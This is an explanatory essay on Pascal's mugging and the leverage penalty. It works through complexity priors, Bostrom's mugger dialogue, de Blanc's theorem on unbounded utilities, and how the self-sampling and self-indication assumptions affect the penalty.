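# Leverage penalties against threats to harm vast numbers of simulated people

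## What is the threat, and why does calculation fail to dismiss it?

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger makes a threat or an offer with finite but enormous claimed stakes, and asks for something small in return. Almost nobody would agree, yet an agent that weighs every outcome by its probability seems bound to, because the claimed stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. One proposed remedy, the leverage penalty, comes from the economist Robin Hanson. Leverage here means the number of people whose fate depends on one person's choice. Hanson reasoned that very few of N people can ever decide the fate of the rest, so the probability of being in that position should start out smaller by a factor of about N.

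Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that belief in God is the better bet, however improbable God may be, because the reward is infinite. The mugging does not require infinite stakes. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, imagined a stranger who claims that our world is a computer simulation and that he is outside it. The stranger demands five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. (The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, explained below.) Yudkowsky later called such a being a Matrix Lord.

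Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) and turned the threat into an offer. For five dollars, the Matrix Lord will save 3↑↑↑↑3 people from death and let them live long and happy lives. The arithmetic stays the same if each death counts as being as bad as each rescue is good. In both cases, paying the five dollars is worth d × N lives, where N is the number of people and d is the difference that paying makes to the probability of the good result. In the threat, d is the probability that the people die if the listener refuses, minus the probability that they die if he pays. In the offer, d is the probability that they are rescued if he pays, minus the probability that they are rescued if he refuses.

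### The rules of the calculation

That product is an expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent's purposes. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay that tries to solve the problem, gives the example of a fair coin that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. The expected gain is half of $6 minus half of $4, or $1, so an agent who cares only about money should take the bet.

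A prior probability is the probability that an agent gives a hypothesis before it looks at the evidence. Evidence then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that one coin in a bag of a hundred has two heads and the rest are fair. The odds that a coin drawn at random is the two-headed one are 1 to 99. Heads is twice as probable with that coin as with a fair one, so after one toss lands heads, the odds are 2 to 99.

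Counting cases can't give us a prior for a hypothesis about the whole world. The usual formal substitute is a complexity penalty, which halves a hypothesis's prior for each bit (a one or zero) needed to specify it. Its best-known version, Solomonoff induction, treats every hypothesis as a computer program and gives it a prior of 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the hypothesis's predictions. This formalizes Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. A 20-bit hypothesis has a prior of one in 1,048,576, so it takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million to 1 to bring it to even odds.

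Evidence strong enough to overcome a very low prior is easier to get than it sounds. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who tosses a coin 20 times and writes down the results ends up confident of a sequence that had a prior probability of about one in a million. They are confident because what they saw was more than a million times more likely if the coin fell that way than if it did not.

The length of a hypothesis in English is a poor guide to its length in bits. "Thor throws the lightning" is shorter than any statement of Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, but a program that simulates Thor is longer than one that simulates the equations because it has to include a whole mind. A program that specifies the Matrix Lord would likewise have to include the laws of the universe above ours, the state of mind that leads him to make his offer, and the channel through which he acts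 on our world. His prior probability is therefore far lower than his short description in English suggests.

Yudkowsky's 2007 post identified the weak point at the start. The penalty depends on a program's length but not on its running time or memory use, and a very short program can compute a very large number or simulate a very large population.

Up-arrow notation, devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, shows how large the mugger's number is. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation: 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3↑(3↑3), or 3 to the power 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the double arrow, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, with 7,625,597,484,987 layers. Nobody could write that number out in ordinary digits, because it has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms (about 10^80).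 The mugger's number has four arrows. It is the last entry in a list that starts with 3, where each later entry is a tower of threes whose height is the entry before it. The list has 3↑↑↑3 entries. This description takes only a few lines, and a program to compute the number would also be short.

### Where the complexity penalty gives out

In 2013 Yudkowsky worked through the problem with smaller numbers, partly because he had found that readers took 3↑↑↑↑3 to be something like a billion. If the Matrix Lord offers to save a googol (10^100) lives, the complexity penalty may well be enough to dismiss the offer. Since 2^-332 is about 10^-100, any hypothesis longer than 332 bits has a prior small enough to more than offset a googol, and it is easy to believe that a higher universe and its inhabitant take more than 332 bits to describe. If the true figure were 400 bits, the prior would be about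 4 × 10^-121 and the expected number of lives saved about 4 × 10^-21, too few to justify paying the five dollars.

If the offer is instead a googolplex of lives, or 10 to the power of a googol, the hypothesis would have to be more than a googol bits long for the penalty to offset it. That is more than 10^20 bits for every atom in the observable universe. But the new hypothesis is only a few bits longer than the old one, because it contains the same Matrix Lord and higher universe, with "10^(10^100)" in place of "10^100".

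Assuming a long description for the rest of the hypothesis does not make the prior small enough to dismiss the threat. If a full description of the Matrix Lord takes a million bits, the prior is about 10^-301,030, a decimal point followed by about three hundred thousand zeros. Multiplying a googolplex by this prior lowers its exponent from 10^100 to 10^100 minus 301,030, a reduction of about 3 parts in 10^95. In 2007, Yudkowsky gave the example of a fraction with as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction has no visible effect either.

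| Lives at stake | Length at which the complexity penalty offsets them |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | about 60 bits |
| 10^80 | about 266 bits |
| 10^100 (a googol) | about 332 bits |
| 10^(10^100) (a googolplex) | about 3.3 × 10^100 bits |

A commenter on the 2007 post suggested that the listener could simply pick a smaller probability, since anyone who can name 3↑↑↑↑3 can also name one divided by 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky replied that an agent has to calculate its probabilities by some procedure, and that the standard procedure does not give a number anywhere near that small. The agent also cannot lower the probability just because the outcome would be dreadful. He cited the physicists who had to work out whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, for whom the number of people who would have died was no evidence about the physics.

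He also considered a penalty on running time and memory, which would make the mugger's enormous simulation improbable, but he thought it was a hack. The penalty would block the mugging, but it would also lead to bad astronomy. An astronomer who applied it should prefer the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since that universe needs much less computation than one with real galaxies.

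A person can dismiss the mugger's threat without knowing where the calculation went wrong. Yudkowsky worried about an artificial agent built to follow the calculation, which would have no other basis for dismissing it. Such an agent would have a problem even if nobody threatened it, because when utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the sum that defines expected utility does not converge.

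### Bostrom's dialogue

Most philosophers know the problem in another form, from Bostrom's (2009) *Pascal's mugging*, a conversation between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Bostrom's Pascal maximises expected utility, which he measures in happy days of life. He values two thousand such days exactly twice as much as one thousand, with no upper limit, and he is not averse to risk. The mugger says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can deliver any finite amount of utility. He asks Pascal how probable it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep whatever promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16.

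The mugger waits until then to name his terms. The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the exchange exactly fair, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, or 10^18. The expected return is 100 days in exchange for one. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Baumann (2009), in a reply in the same issue of the journal, traced the problem to the order of events. The mugger chooses the reward after Pascal has committed himself to a probability, so the mugger can always choose one that is large enough. A more careful Pascal would hear the promise before giving a probability. Bostrom's Pascal does this early in the conversation, when he gives one chance in a thousand of getting 100 livres back and says that the chance of getting 20,000 is much lower.

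Hiller and Hasan continued the dialogue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023). Their Pascal offers a formula instead of a single probability. The chance of receiving x days of bliss is 1 divided by 10^6 × (x + 1,000). Because the chance falls as fast as the reward rises, no such promise is ever worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then brings in his Boss, who says that behind any promise of x days there will be 2^x others like him, each silently promising the same. Once Pascal adds up all the promises he might be made, the total has no limit. He replaces x with 2^x in his formula, and the total is tiny again. The mugger asks why he should prefer the new formula, apart from wanting to keep his wallet. Pascal admits that he has no clear idea what the formula should look like, except that it must keep the total finite.

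Yudkowsky objects that the stakes in Bostrom's version are too small. About 60 bits of complexity, less than it takes to store eight characters of text, are enough to offset stakes of 10^18. Yudkowsky says he would happily give a random stranger less than one chance in 10^18 of being a Matrix Lord, which is low enough to refuse the deal. In his view the difficulty begins with two exponentiations, as in a googolplex, because no plausible description is long enough to offset stakes of that size. He adds that ordinary claims about the ordinary universe, with its 10^80 atoms, do not involve stakes that large, and he regrets that people came to use "Pascal's mugging" for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whether or not the probability of success is low.

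This criticism is right about the number but a little unfair to the dialogue. Bostrom's mugger claims he can deliver any finite amount, and he stops at 10^18 because Pascal's answer makes that enough. He would have promised more to a more sceptical Pascal. Still, the two versions raise different problems. Bostrom's Pascal gets into trouble because he states in advance a probability that covers every promise, and Baumann's advice would help him. It would not help Yudkowsky's agent, which can hear the full number before calculating and will still arrive at a prior that is much too large. This difference is easy to miss because later philosophers have often used stakes similar to Bostrom's. In Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, for example, the reader hears the promise first, but the stranger offers to save only a quadrillion people.

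### Might the mugger do the opposite?

The argument so far assumes that paying helps, and the most natural reply is that nobody knows this. Someone who can simulate a googolplex of people might kill them because he got the money, or he might be running a test that one passes by refusing. Tom McCabe, one of the first to comment on the 2007 post, compared the threat with the possibility that typing "QWERTYUIOP" will cause a near-infinity of suffering somewhere outside the simulation. Typing it might equally prevent that suffering, so people go on typing. Another commenter said that the reversed hypothesis is as complex as the original and has the same evidence for it. If so, d is zero, and d times N is also zero, however large N is.

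The same argument has long been used against Pascal's wager. For each god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who rewards disbelief, and since all the rewards are infinite, it is easy to claim that they cancel. That claim is harder to make with finite numbers. If N is a googolplex, the value of paying stays below one life only if the two probabilities agree to about a googol decimal places. Suppose that the chance of the mugger having his powers is 10^-100, and that a being with such powers is more likely to do what he said than the reverse by a margin of one in a billion. Then d is 10^-109, and d × N is, for all practical purposes, still a googolplex. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could rely on an agent that computes these probabilities, without wanting them to be equal, to find them equal to that precision. He would call a negative d the same problem, since a tiny probability would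 still determine the decision. The agent would then refuse the mugger even if paying him had some ordinary benefit as large as saving the Earth.

The cancellation has a better defence than Yudkowsky's question allows for. People give heads and tails exactly equal probability without measuring anything, because they know of nothing that favours either side. Hiller and Hasan rely on a similar symmetry. In their dialogue, a stranger suggests that a second visitor from the Seventh Dimension might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days precisely because he turned the first one down. On this account, the mugger tricks Pascal by mentioning the wild possibilities on one side of the choice and leaving out their counterparts on the other. As far as Pascal can tell, the two sets have the same expected value. Hiller and Hasan still count small risks when the symmetry fails. A needless drive, for example,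 has a tiny chance of making the climate worse and an even smaller chance of making it better.

Typing "QWERTYUIOP" stops being a good comparison here, because the mugger has named one of the two outcomes and nobody has said what those keys do. Hiller and Hasan answer that the mugger's words should not raise Pascal's credence at all. A being with unlimited powers would hardly bother to beg for a wallet, but a swindler would, so the request is evidence against the powers. This argument is sound as far as it goes, and with Bostrom's numbers it could settle the matter. If Pascal had overlooked a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1,000 against the mugger, including it would cut his expected 100 days to a tenth of a day. But a factor of a thousand is negligible when the stakes are a googolplex.

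The point also concerns the wrong probability. However unlikely the powers are, it matters whether a being who had them and said "pay or they die" would be even slightly more likely to kill after a refusal than after a payment. One commenter illustrated the asymmetry with a mugger who has robbed the same person before, for small sums, and has kept his word each time. Another replied that the sensible conclusion is that the man has now lost his mind. That is the sensible conclusion, but it isn't certain, and if it is wrong, his record still makes him more likely to kill after a refusal than after a payment.

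The symmetry therefore has to hold exactly, given everything the agent knows about threats, promises and whoever makes them. Hiller and Hasan's stranger partly concedes this when he says that if the two sets were not equal, perhaps Pascal should take the offer. d × N could also stay small without this symmetry. Paying cannot change the probability of the outcome by more than the probability that the outcome depends on the payment. If the latter were no larger than about 1/N, d × N could not get large, whatever the mugger intended.

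## How does the penalty work, and how large must it be?

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post *Pascal's Mugging* on 21 October 2007, Robin Hanson gave a reason to think that the probability is that small. Other readers had proposed a low prior for any outcome in which a great many people get hurt. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such outcomes have "a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect".

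Hanson's remark could mean that a stranger's claim that he can hurt a vast number of people is poor evidence that he can. It could also mean that hardly anyone is ever in a position to decide what happens to so many people. The word "claims" suggests the first reading, but Michael Vassar, another commenter, took up the second. He agreed that such outcomes have a low correlation with what one random person *can* effect, and said that this was fairly trivial to prove. Yudkowsky replied that he had first thought Hanson was lowering the probabilities arbitrarily, and that the mention of a proof had made him look for a reason. His reason was that 3↑↑↑↑3 people "can't all have sole control over each other's existence". He concluded that the probability of one person's decision controlling all the others has to shrink in proportion to their number. He later called this a leverage penalty.

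Doubts about testimony can't produce a penalty of that size. One commenter considered strangers who claim they can kill more and more people, from one up to 3↑↑↑3, and argued that the evidence he would want grows as fast as the claim. Another answered that 3↑↑↑3 is "simply too big for that argument to work". Suppose the complexity penalty gives a Matrix Lord with a googolplex of prisoners a prior of 2^-400. For his words to lower this to one in a googolplex, a Matrix Lord who could carry out the threat would have to be roughly a googolplex times less likely to make it than a swindler. Swindlers may make such threats more often, but nothing we know about either supports a ratio that large. Doubts about testimony also don't apply to possibilities that nobody has mentioned, which cause the agent the same problem.

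The remark about power is more useful because it concerns the listener's power as well as the mugger's. Paying makes sense only if the listener's choice decides the fate of N people, and one commenter explained why this is the improbable part. We can easily imagine a world in which everybody meets one absurdly powerful person, but not one in which everybody has that kind of power over others, because too many people would control the same thing. The wiki of LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's post, describes the penalty as falling on hypotheses that put us in a unique position to affect large numbers of people who can't affect us in the same way.

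### Counting the deciders

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky turned this into a count. Nobody decides another person's fate entirely alone, so he had to define how much influence is enough. He calls a person "solely responsible" for an event if the chain of causes leading to it runs through at most 10 people's decisions. At most 10 people can then be solely responsible for any one event. He similarly defines a fate as something so important to a person that at most 10 decisions of that size could determine how well their life goes, to within 50 per cent. The number 10 is arbitrary, and another fixed number would change only the constant in the result.

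Suppose that in a world of M people, at most 10 decisions settle any one person's fate, and at most 10 people are responsible for each decision. Each person's fate is then decided by at most 100 people, so there are at most 100 × M pairs of a decider and a person whose fate they decide. Someone who decides the fates of X people is the decider in X of these pairs. If D people each have that much leverage, then D × X is at most 100 × M, so their share of the population, D/M, is at most 100/X.

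In a world of a billion people, for example, at most 100,000, or one in ten thousand, can each decide the fates of a million. For people who each decide a googol fates, the share is at most one in 10^98, however large the world is. An agent that doesn't know which world it lives in can apply the limit to every finite world it considers possible, and the average share over those worlds can't exceed the limit either.

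Yudkowsky adds that the argument also works without referring to people. It can use a causal graph, a diagram in which each node stands for an event or a state of affairs and arrows run from causes to their effects. The agent then doesn't have to decide who counts as a person. A node's position with respect to 3↑↑↑3 others counts as unique if no more than 100 nodes share it. In a finite graph, the chance that a randomly chosen node has such a position is at most about 100 in 3↑↑↑3. The count fails for infinite graphs and infinite populations.

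It also shows why the word "unique" matters. If each event in a chain of a million causes the next, every event in the first half affects at least half a million later ones. Likewise, anyone with enough descendants has some effect on a very large number of lives. If any influence counted as leverage, enormous leverage would be common. The penalty applies to influence that very few others share.

To turn a share of the population into a probability for a particular agent, the agent has to reason as if it might have been anyone, before it looks at who it is. An early objector saw that a mugger could exploit this step by promising that his victims will know they are victims. A listener without this knowledge can then tell that, if the threat is real, he is the one who decides. The threat is still short to describe, so Solomonoff induction still gives it far too large a prior. The objector concluded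 that the agent would have to abandon or change Solomonoff induction. He was right that the penalty is an addition to the usual prior. Whether the addition is justified depends on how an agent should reason about which observer it is, a question on which the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions differ.

If the agent does accept the limit, the size of the threat stops mattering. The difference that paying makes, d, is then at most 100/N, so d × N is at most 100 lives for any N. If the mugger goes from 3↑↑↑3 people to 3↑↑↑4, which is a tower of threes with 3↑↑↑3 layers, he raises the stakes and lowers the limit on d by the same factor, so the maximum is still 100 lives.

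Saving a hundred lives for five dollars would still be an excellent bargain. But a hundred is only an upper limit, and it doesn't factor in how unlikely Matrix Lords are. The limit protects the agent from a mugger who keeps naming larger numbers, but it doesn't yet give the agent a reason to refuse.

### How fast must the probability fall?

Philosophers came to a similar idea through Bostrom's dialogue about Pascal. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, describes a game in which you name a number, then I name one, and the higher number wins. Few people would play it if they had to go first. He then changes the rules so that you name n, I name m, and I win if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, because m × 1/n is greater than 1 exactly when m is greater than n, but it now looks like a calculation of expected value. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal agrees to go first by giving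 his probability before he hears the promise.

The online post *Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification* puts the same point in logical notation. The probability P must be a function of the stake X, so the listener can hold that, for every X, P(X) × X is too small to matter.

This shows that the probability may depend on the stake, but not why it should fall so quickly. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post, argues against Baumann that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any amount. If he can produce a quadrillion happy days, he can presumably produce a quintillion, and the probability that he has magic doesn't depend on which number he promises.

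One reader replied that a probability for "any promise" covers a whole range of promises, so Pascal should revise it once he hears which one the mugger has made. If Pascal gives the mugger one chance in 10^30 of keeping any promise, and the mugger then promises an easy card trick, Pascal should think that he will probably see one. That is true, but a card trick doesn't need magic, as a quadrillion happy days would, so the example gives no reason for the probability to fall in proportion to the size of the promise between two promises that both need magic. Another reader asked for a proof that it does, and nobody produced one.

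Hanson's argument provides the missing reason, at least when the stakes are other people's lives. The same magic might work on any number of victims, but the share of people who can decide the fates of N others still falls as N rises.

It is less clear that the probability should fall at exactly this rate. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern compares three kinds of agent. If the agent's probability falls more slowly than the reward grows, the mugger can raise his offer until the agent accepts. If it falls faster, Gwern says, the mugger can split his offer. Instead of asking for $20, he asks for a penny and says he will ask 1,999 more times. The agent finds each smaller promise far more credible, so it hands over the $20 one penny at a time. Gwern tries to repair this agent by lowering all its probabilities, but the mugger can then ask for fractions of a penny. Gwern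 concludes that the probability should be exactly inversely proportional to the reward, because then it makes no difference whether the mugger makes one large offer or a billion small ones.

The expected values work against him. The table shows how many happy days the agent should expect if it calculates the probability of each promise separately.

| Probability of a promise of N days | One promise of 10^6 days | One promise of 10^12 days | A thousand promises of 10^3 days each |
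|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√N | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 31,600 |
| 1/N | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1/N² | one millionth | one trillionth | 1 |

If a promise of N days has a 1/N probability of being kept, it is worth one expected day whatever its size. A single promise of a million days is therefore worth one expected day, while a thousand promises of a thousand days each are worth a thousand in total. If the mugger asks for money worth ten days in exchange for the full million, the agent will refuse the single promise but accept the thousand smaller ones. Splitting helps the mugger whenever smaller promises are more credible than larger ones, which holds under both 1/N and 1/N², so it can't be a reason to prefer 1/N.

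A better defence is for the agent to treat the thousand offers as one. They all come from the same man and depend on the same powers, so the agent should give each the probability that suits their combined total. This works equally well with 1/N and 1/N².

Gwern has two other arguments for exact proportion, one of which is that the agent can learn. Suppose its probability is c/N, so any promise has expected value c. If c is too high, the agent will accept some bad offers, but it can lower c each time the mugger fails to deliver, so Gwern says its losses are finite. This is correct if c falls fast enough. For example, if every broken promise halves c, the agent's total losses never exceed twice c's starting value. But the agent has to find out that the mugger broke his promise. Pascal will, because Bostrom's mugger is due back the next day. Yudkowsky's mugger, however, promises to spare people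 in a simulation that the listener can't see, and no number of payments will reveal whether they ever existed.

Gwern also argues, as an intuition and not a proof, that 3↑↑↑↑3 is simple only in our mathematical language. In other languages its shortest description is very long, and he suggests that the average length over all languages is about 3↑↑↑↑3. This argument has two problems. First, we can convert a description from one language to another by adding a translation program, whose length doesn't depend on the number described. A language that needs 3↑↑↑↑3 symbols to describe 3↑↑↑↑3 must therefore need an enormous program to translate from ours, and an agent that prefers simplicity has little reason to give such a language equal weight. Second, if the average length really were N bits, the complexity penalty would be 2^-N, which is far smaller than 1/N.

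So Gwern is right that the probability must fall at least as fast as N rises, because otherwise the mugger can always raise his offer. Gwern's argument against a faster fall fails. Hanson's argument also allows a faster fall, since it only sets an upper limit on the probability.

### Why 1/N is not enough

Yudkowsky shows in a short dialogue that a 1/N penalty is too weak by itself. A mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people for five dollars, and the listener gives this a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3. The mugger points out that five dollars would then save one expected life, which is a good bargain. The listener asks whether the mugger would save 3↑↑↑3/500 people for a penny, and the mugger agrees. The probability of that is 500/3↑↑↑3, so the penny also saves one expected life, and the listener pays it.

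The size of the threat can't raise the value of the offer above one life, but nothing lowers it below one life either, and the mugger can ask for as little as he likes. A reader of the 2010 post had proposed that any decision theory should put an upper limit on probability times utility. Another asked what the limit would be, and said that if it were worth 20 happy years, muggers would take from the agent until it could barely keep from starving. The first reader then proposed a stronger requirement, that the product should shrink towards zero as the utility grows. A probability of 1/N meets the original requirement but not the stronger one.

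The agent also has to add up the expected lives saved under every hypothesis it considers possible, including those nobody has mentioned. If it gives a probability of 1/N to saving N lives, 1/(N + 1) to saving N + 1 lives, and so on, each hypothesis contributes one expected life and the total is infinite. A similar sum appears in the St. Petersburg game, which Pascal pays a million rubles to play in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, winning four. The player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives 2^n rubles if n heads came first. The probability halves each time the prize doubles, so each possible prize adds half a ruble to the expected value. There are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected value is infinite.

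An agent also can't consistently give a probability of 1/N to every N if the hypotheses exclude one another. Their probabilities can't total more than 1, but the sum of 1/N over all whole numbers has no limit. Even if the sum starts at a very large number, it passes 1 before N reaches three times that number.

To fix this, Yudkowsky also applies the complexity penalty. If a hypothesis takes K bits to specify and lets the agent affect N lives, its prior is about 2^-K divided by N. Multiplying this prior by N gives the expected number of lives, about 2^-K. If the Matrix Lord hypothesis takes 400 bits to specify, the offer is worth about 4 × 10^-121 lives, however many people he claims to have. That is too little to justify paying even a penny, let alone five dollars. Naming a larger number may even reduce the offer's value, because if the new number takes 10 more bits to describe, the value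 falls by a factor of about a thousand.

Yudkowsky says that with both penalties "the whole thing should converge", and it does. In Solomonoff induction, no complete program is the beginning of another, so a computer can tell where each program ends. The strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on form such a set, and their penalties of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on add up to 1. By Kraft's inequality, the penalties of any such set add up to at most 1. The expected number of lives over all the agent's hypotheses is therefore at most one, or at most 100 if the leverage penalty is 100/N. An observation with a prior probability of q can multiply this total by at most 1/q, so evidence can raise the total but can't make it infinite.

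The combined prior also satisfies the stronger requirement from the 2010 discussion. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so as N grows without limit, K must eventually grow too, and 2^-K shrinks towards zero. It shrinks very slowly and unevenly, since 3↑↑↑↑3 has a much shorter description than most numbers with a hundred digits.

Yudkowsky's count leads to the same result in another way. A world of M people contains at most 100 × M pairs of deciders and people whose fates they decide, so the average person in any finite world decides at most 100 fates. The complexity penalty gives the possible worlds weights that add up to at most 1, so the average over all of them is also at most 100. The infinite sum came from treating 1/N as the actual probability for every N at once. That contradicts the count, because if one person in N had leverage N, for every N up to a million,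 the average person would decide a million fates instead of at most 100.

Hiller and Hasan's mugger complains that Pascal had no reason for his second formula except to keep his wallet. The complexity penalty also answers this complaint, because the faster fall in probability comes from a penalty that the agent already applied to every hypothesis, whether or not anyone was threatening it. The leverage penalty still needs its own justification. Yudkowsky asked whether the two penalties are compatible, and sketched a multiverse in which both would match the actual frequencies.

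### De Blanc's theorem

A theorem seems to rule out any such solution. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered an agent whose environment is an unknown function that takes a whole number and returns another. The agent has tried a finite number of inputs and wants to calculate the expected utility of one it hasn't tried.

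De Blanc assumes that the agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far, and that these probabilities have a computable lower bound. This means that some procedure can take any program and return a positive number no greater than the probability of the function that program computes. The agent's utility depends on the output, and the size of that utility must be at least that of some computable function that grows without limit. Under these conditions the expected utility of the untried input is undefined, because the sum doesn't converge.

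The proof uses a function B that no computable function can always stay above. If all programs are numbered, B(x) is the largest output that any program up to number x produces from the untried input. If some computable function f always stayed above B, one could write a program that works out its own number, x, and returns f(x). B(x) would then be at least f(x), which contradicts the assumption. De Blanc strengthens this to show that B overtakes every computable function infinitely often.

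De Blanc then constructs hypotheses that agree with everything the agent has seen and give the untried input an output whose utility is at least B(x) in size. Because the probabilities have a computable lower bound, their reciprocals can't grow faster than some computable function, and B overtakes that function infinitely often. Each time it does, the utility multiplied by the probability is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge. He concludes that the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge only if the function is bounded, meaning it has both a ceiling and a floor.

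*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and perceives, and must choose a policy for the whole future. The utility depends on the agent's full sequence of perceptions. If it is unbounded both above and below, in a sense that a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. If it is unbounded only above, the expected utility is either undefined or infinite.

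De Blanc mentions several ways to avoid this result, the simplest of which is a bounded utility function. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, have a utility function that no program can compute, or care about something other than its perceptions. According to the LessWrong wiki, people sometimes misread his theorem as proof that no agent with an unbounded utility function can be consistent, which nobody has demonstrated.

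The combined prior is another way to avoid the theorem, because it doesn't have the computable lower bound that the theorem requires. The complexity penalty alone does have one. Anyone can count the bits in a program without running it, and the prior of the function it computes is at least 2 to the power of minus that number. The leverage penalty also depends on N, the number of people whose fates depend on the agent under the hypothesis, and in general the only way to find N is to run the program. If 2^-K/N had a computable lower bound, one divided by that bound would be a computable upper limit on N for every program. But short programs can produce populations that grow as fast as B, which no computable function can stay above, so no such bound exists.

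This escape works only if the agent's utility grows no faster than the number of people the penalty counts. De Blanc's theorem assumes that utility depends on perceptions. He calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable of his assumptions, and compares it to assuming that a person cares about his perception of his family and friends and not about them. Someone who worries about the people in the mugger's simulation doesn't fit the assumption, since he will never perceive them, but an agent that wants the number on a screen to be as large as possible does. A hypothesis that the screen will show 3↑↑↑3 need not make anyone's fate depend on the agent, so the leverage penalty doesn't lower its probability. The theorem therefore still applies to this agent, and the agent's expected utilities don't converge.

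## Which theories of self-location support the penalty?

The number of deciders limits the share of people who can have leverage, but an agent still needs a reason to treat that share as its own probability of having leverage. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2013 post thought that ordinary probability was reason enough. Suppose there are 7 chances in a billion that aliens will arrive next year and appoint an Overlord of Earth. Any one person's chance of getting the job is that probability divided by the seven billion people the aliens could pick, or one in 10^18. The reader thought the mugging worked the same way, except that there are 3↑↑↑↑3 candidates if the mugger is telling the truth. Someone replied that this might depend on whether one accepts SSA or SIA, two rival theories of self-location.

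A theory of self-location is a rule for how strongly an observer should believe that it is a particular observer in a particular possible world. Earth has seven billion people whether or not the aliens come, but far more people exist if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. Theories that agree about the aliens can therefore disagree about the mugger, because his honesty affects the size of the population.

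### Actual and possible observers

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer reasons as if it were drawn at random from a set of observers in the actual world, called its reference class. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) illustrates the rule with a dungeon of a hundred prisoners, one to a cell. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and each prisoner has to guess the colour of his own. Under SSA, he should be 90 per cent confident that it is blue. If all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety of them win.

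In a second dungeon, a machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine stops. If it lands heads, the machine creates 99 more people, in cells 2 to 100. Under SSA, someone who wakes up in a cell and can't see its number should give heads a probability of 1/2. He then steps outside and finds that his cell is number 1. This was certain if the coin landed tails but had only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed heads, so the probability of heads falls to 1/101.

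The leverage penalty works in the same way. Cell 1 corresponds to the position of the person who hears a true threat, and the coin landing heads corresponds to a world with very many other people in it. When the observer learns that he is in this rare position, the odds of the populous world fall by a factor equal to its population.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an observer weights each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be him, given his evidence. A prisoner who doesn't know his cell number then gives heads a probability of 100/101, because heads would put a hundred people in his situation and tails only one. Once he sees that he is in cell 1, each outcome contains one person with his evidence, and the probability of heads returns to 1/2. His discovery lowers the odds of heads by a factor of a hundred, as it does under SSA, but under SIA the larger population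 had already raised those odds by the same factor.

The two rules also give different answers about the future of humanity. Bostrom illustrates the Doomsday argument with someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that only 200 billion humans will ever live, and a 95 per cent chance that 200 trillion will. About 60 billion people were born before this person. Under SSA, being born in that position is a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion, so the probability of the smaller total rises from 5 to 98 per cent. Ken Olum's *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* avoids this conclusion by treating possible observers in the same way as actual ones, which is the idea behind SIA. An observer is then more likely to exist in a long-lived race, which exactly cancels the Doomsday argument. It also cancels the leverage penalty, which has the same form.

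### The mugging under each rule

A model with two worlds makes the difference precise. The model is original to this report, and its figures are arbitrary. World W has a prior probability of p. It contains an honest Matrix Lord's N victims and one listener, who decides their fate. Only the listener hears the Matrix Lord's story. World O has a prior close to 1. It is an ordinary world with M people, k of whom hear the same story from a mugger who is lying.

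If the reference class includes everyone, the chance of hearing the story is 1/(N + 1) in W and k/M in O. Under SSA, the odds of W against O are therefore about pM/(kN) to 1. Multiplying by the N lives at stake gives pM/k, which does not depend on N. If p is 10^-30 (the prior of a hypothesis about 100 bits long), M is 10^11 and k is 1,000, the listener should expect 10^-22 lives to be at stake, whether the mugger names a trillion people or 3↑↑↑3.

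Under SIA, W contains one person who could be the listener and O contains k of them, so the odds of W to O are p to k. The expected number of lives is Np/k, or N × 10^-33. This reaches one life when N is 10^33 and keeps growing in proportion to N, so for a googolplex of victims it is still practically a googolplex.

SSA gives the lower figure only if the victims belong to the listener's reference class. If the class includes only people who hear a mugger's story, everyone in it has heard the story in both W and O, so hearing it is no evidence for either world. The odds stay at p to 1, and the expected number of lives is Np, a thousand times higher than under SIA.

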